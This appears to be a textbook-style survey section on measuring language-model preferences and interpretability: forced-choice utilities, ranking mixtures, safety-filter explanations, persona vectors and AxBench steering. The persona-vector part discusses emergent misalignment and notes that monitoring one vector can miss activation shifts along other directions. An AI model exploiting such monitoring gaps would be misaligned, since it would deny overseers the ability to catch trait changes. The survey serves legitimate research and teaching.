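Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced GPT-4o's ranking of countries. They asked the model to compare lives in 11 countries, using two response scales. It favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but on a five-point scale it chose "no preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries got the same score.

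They found similar instability elsewhere. Five models answered 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In a simulated hiring task, asking models to give reasons before rating cover letters changed which cultural style they favoured.

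*Utility Engineering* partly answers this criticism. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, it picks "A", whichever option is listed first. It consistently picks the money if the sum is $10,000, and the car if it is $1,000. They interpret always picking "A" as expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders turns it into a 50% preference. Averaging also improved the held-out fit. A forced choice can therefore register indifference, but GPT-4o's choices between countries still leaned one way.

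The leaning is also fairly regular. Zhou and Ackerman's utilities for lives in different countries predicted 93% of held-out choices. But each outcome combines a nationality with a number of lives, so a simple preference for saving more people could explain part of this accuracy.

Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, punctuation, wording and option labels, and placed the question after long software logs. The utilities from different versions correlated strongly. But every version required a choice between two options, so these checks could not reveal the effect of allowing a neutral answer. A correlation across very different outcomes can also stay high when a few closely ranked outcomes swap places.

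The two results are compatible. GPT-4o leans towards some countries when it has to choose, but declines to choose when given a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such a preference if asked outright. The forced-choice result is more relevant to a program that makes a model pick one of two aid projects, while the neutral-option result is more relevant to a user who asks for the model's opinion. Neither format alone justifies a general claim about what the model values.

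### One ordering or several

A single utility function can also hide several different rankings. Suppose a model answers each question from one of three rankings, chosen at random with equal probability:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. The best-fitting single utility function gives all three outcomes the same value, so it predicts 50% for every pair. A reader would conclude that the model is indifferent, although every answer came from a definite ranking. The opposite effects of x₁ in x₁·x₂ cancel in the same way.

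*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models for such mixtures. The test relies on a rule that holds whenever the utilities are fixed and the noise is the same for every outcome. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. Nearly all combinations of model and task broke this rule by more than chance would explain, and the violations remained when the wording and order stayed the same.

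This does not rule out the formula in *Utility Engineering*, which allows more noise for some outcomes than others. With means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.02, 0.02 and 4, A beats B almost every time but beats C only 84% of the time, so a single set of utilities can break the rule. A majority cycle is stronger evidence, because in this formula the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in dilemmas about a runaway car. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

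They then fitted mixtures of up to five rankings. On held-out pairs, the mixtures predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and on comparing the half-lives of isotopes. The components can also reveal inconsistencies that a single ranking would hide. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two components ranked Denver third by population among 50 American cities, while the main component ranked it 41st.

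The number of rankings is less certain. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, and some estimates for real models are close to five. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several rankings. Larger or newer models may be more consistent. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking in three of the four tasks but about three for judging jokes.

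A related problem arises when a language model estimates someone else's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers are $50 for one item and $30 for another, the person should want $20 to swap the first for the second. The models' answers broke rules like this one, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers accurately.

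### Do the utilities predict other behaviour?

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the utilities carry over to other tasks by offering models outcomes as rewards. They asked each model to enter a competition with an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcome.

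| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse on these tasks and that the judges could detect the difference. The last row also shows that the models did not ignore what the sponsor would fund.

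The experiment is good evidence that the utilities do not act as incentives for better writing, though other kinds of behaviour may still depend on preferences. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict their choices in the last round of several games, where no later moves matter. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would receive.

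### Rules for models that judge text

Another kind of surrogate describes a language model's judgements with rules. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, applied one to two safety filters, language models that label text as harmful or harmless. One filter wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. Their method, GloVE, builds its rules in four steps:

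1. A language model proposes concepts that support each possible label, such as "distressing imagery" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless.
2. LIME picks out the words that most affected the filter's decision.
3. A language model discards any concept that those words do not support.
4. The method groups similar concepts from many texts and turns the groups into rules, such as "harmful if the text describes cutting off heads, despite a culinary context".

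They compared GloVE with GELPE, an older method that fits a decision tree to locally important words. The table gives fidelity on three of their seven datasets:

| Filter and dataset | GloVE | GELPE |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, HarmBench | 98% | 34% |
| Granite Guardian, SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% |
| Granite Guardian, XSTest | 74% | 52% |
| LlamaGuard, HarmBench | 97% | 99% |
| LlamaGuard, SafeRLHF | 70% | 61% |
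| LlamaGuard, XSTest | 60% | 63% |

HarmBench contains harmful requests, so a surrogate that labeled every request harmful would probably score well there. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and fidelity was much lower there. GELPE's 63% fidelity for LlamaGuard came with an F1 score of 0.08, which suggests that its tree labeled almost every request harmless, like the constant surrogates for the credit-default network.

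GloVE's results may also depend on the run or the test sample. Gajcin and colleagues report its fidelity twice, and the two figures differ by up to nine percentage points for the same filter and dataset. In a study with 18 people, those who saw GloVE's rules predicted the filter's labels correctly 60% of the time, compared with 58% for GELPE.

Both methods start from local explanations, so they are partly a form of aggregation. Gajcin and colleagues describe GloVE's concepts as causally grounded, but step 3 only checks whether the words fit the concept. They tested the rules on paraphrased and misspelled texts without checking whether adding or removing a concept changes the filter's label.

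*RewardExplainer* (2026) makes such a check easier by requiring each concept to describe something that a small edit could add or remove. It explains reward models, which score responses to help train language models. A language model proposes the concepts as reasons for a higher score, such as better reasoning or needless length.

An analyst who cannot look inside a commercial language model might instead study an open model that behaves similarly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) warns that the open model can match the closed model's predictions without matching its attributions, much like some of the random forest surrogates that Mairhöfer and colleagues tested.

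### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a language model's activations that correspond to personality traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary words. One group of prompts tells the model to show the trait, and another tells it to suppress the trait. The persona vector is

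v = average activations when showing the trait − average activations when suppressing it

A persona vector is a difference-of-means CAV, the kind that varied least between random sets in Wenkmann and Garreau's tests. The prompts that ask for the trait serve as the concept set. The other prompts replace the random set, but they ask for the opposite of the trait, so a persona vector is closer to a relative CAV such as "striped against dotted". If the model answers the same questions under both sets of prompts, the topics cancel out, as the lighting did in the example of striped images. Any other difference between the two sets of answers, such as a more dramatic tone when the model plays a villain, remains in the vector.

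Researchers add αv to the activations while the model writes and observe whether the text changes, whereas TCAV calculates a slope. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Adding αv intervenes on the model, so it provides direct evidence that the direction affects behaviour.

Persona vectors can also help predict the side effects of training. Sometimes a model retrained on a narrow task develops a broader trait that appears in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that researchers used persona vectors to predict and control such changes, and describes the retraining as shifting the model's activations along the persona vector.

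Suppose the vector, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8), and retraining changes the average activations by (1, 2). The shift along the vector is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2, which would suggest a stronger trait. A change of (0.8, −0.6) gives a shift of zero, so monitoring this vector would not reveal the effects of that change. As with any concept test, an analyst has to choose in advance which traits to monitor.

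*Where is the Mind?* goes further and calls persona vectors the mechanistic basis of emergent misalignment. Steering shows that moving activations along a direction is enough to change the trait, but not that retraining changed the trait only in that way.

The directions can still work after much more training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from early versions of OLMo-3-7B, before it had learned to follow instructions, and added them to the finished model. The vectors still changed how strongly the model showed four traits.

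A model may have a trait even if analysts fail to find a vector for it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits for which the usual prompts gave no working direction, but a vector from a related, retrained version of the model could supply one. When two traits were combined, they interfered with each other only if the model showed neither by default, so the effect of one vector can depend on which others an analyst adds.

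### AxBench: finding a concept and changing the text

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared difference-of-means directions with other methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at two layers of each model. Each concept had 144 training examples. Half were responses that GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept, and half were Gemma's ordinary responses, which served as the random set. Because different models wrote the two halves, a direction could partly reflect which model wrote a response.

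The first task was to detect the concept in new text. The score was the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. The test included words with several meanings to catch methods that react to a word instead of the concept.

The second task was to make the model include the concept while following an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which a low rating reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but 2, 2 and 0 give 0. For methods that add a direction, Wu and colleagues chose the strength that scored best for each concept on half of the instructions, then measured the score on the other half.

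| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an efficient form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference of means and the linear classifier detected concepts about equally well, but the difference of means steered the model more than twice as well. This fits Pahde and colleagues' results with images. High detection scores are easier to achieve than they look, since counting words did nearly as well without using the network's activations.

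Asking for the concept in a prompt worked far better than adding any direction. Stronger steering made the models follow instructions less well. These results do not transfer directly to persona vectors, because many of the concepts were about particular words or topics, not personality traits.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. It learns these directions without concept labels, so someone has to find and label the useful ones afterwards. Wu and colleagues used their training examples to choose the directions, which improved detection to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a different supervised procedure to select and label the directions. On the same benchmark, their steering performance came close to that of LoRA, which had scored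 well below prompting. The autoencoders' poor steering scores were therefore at least partly due to how researchers had chosen and labelled the directions.
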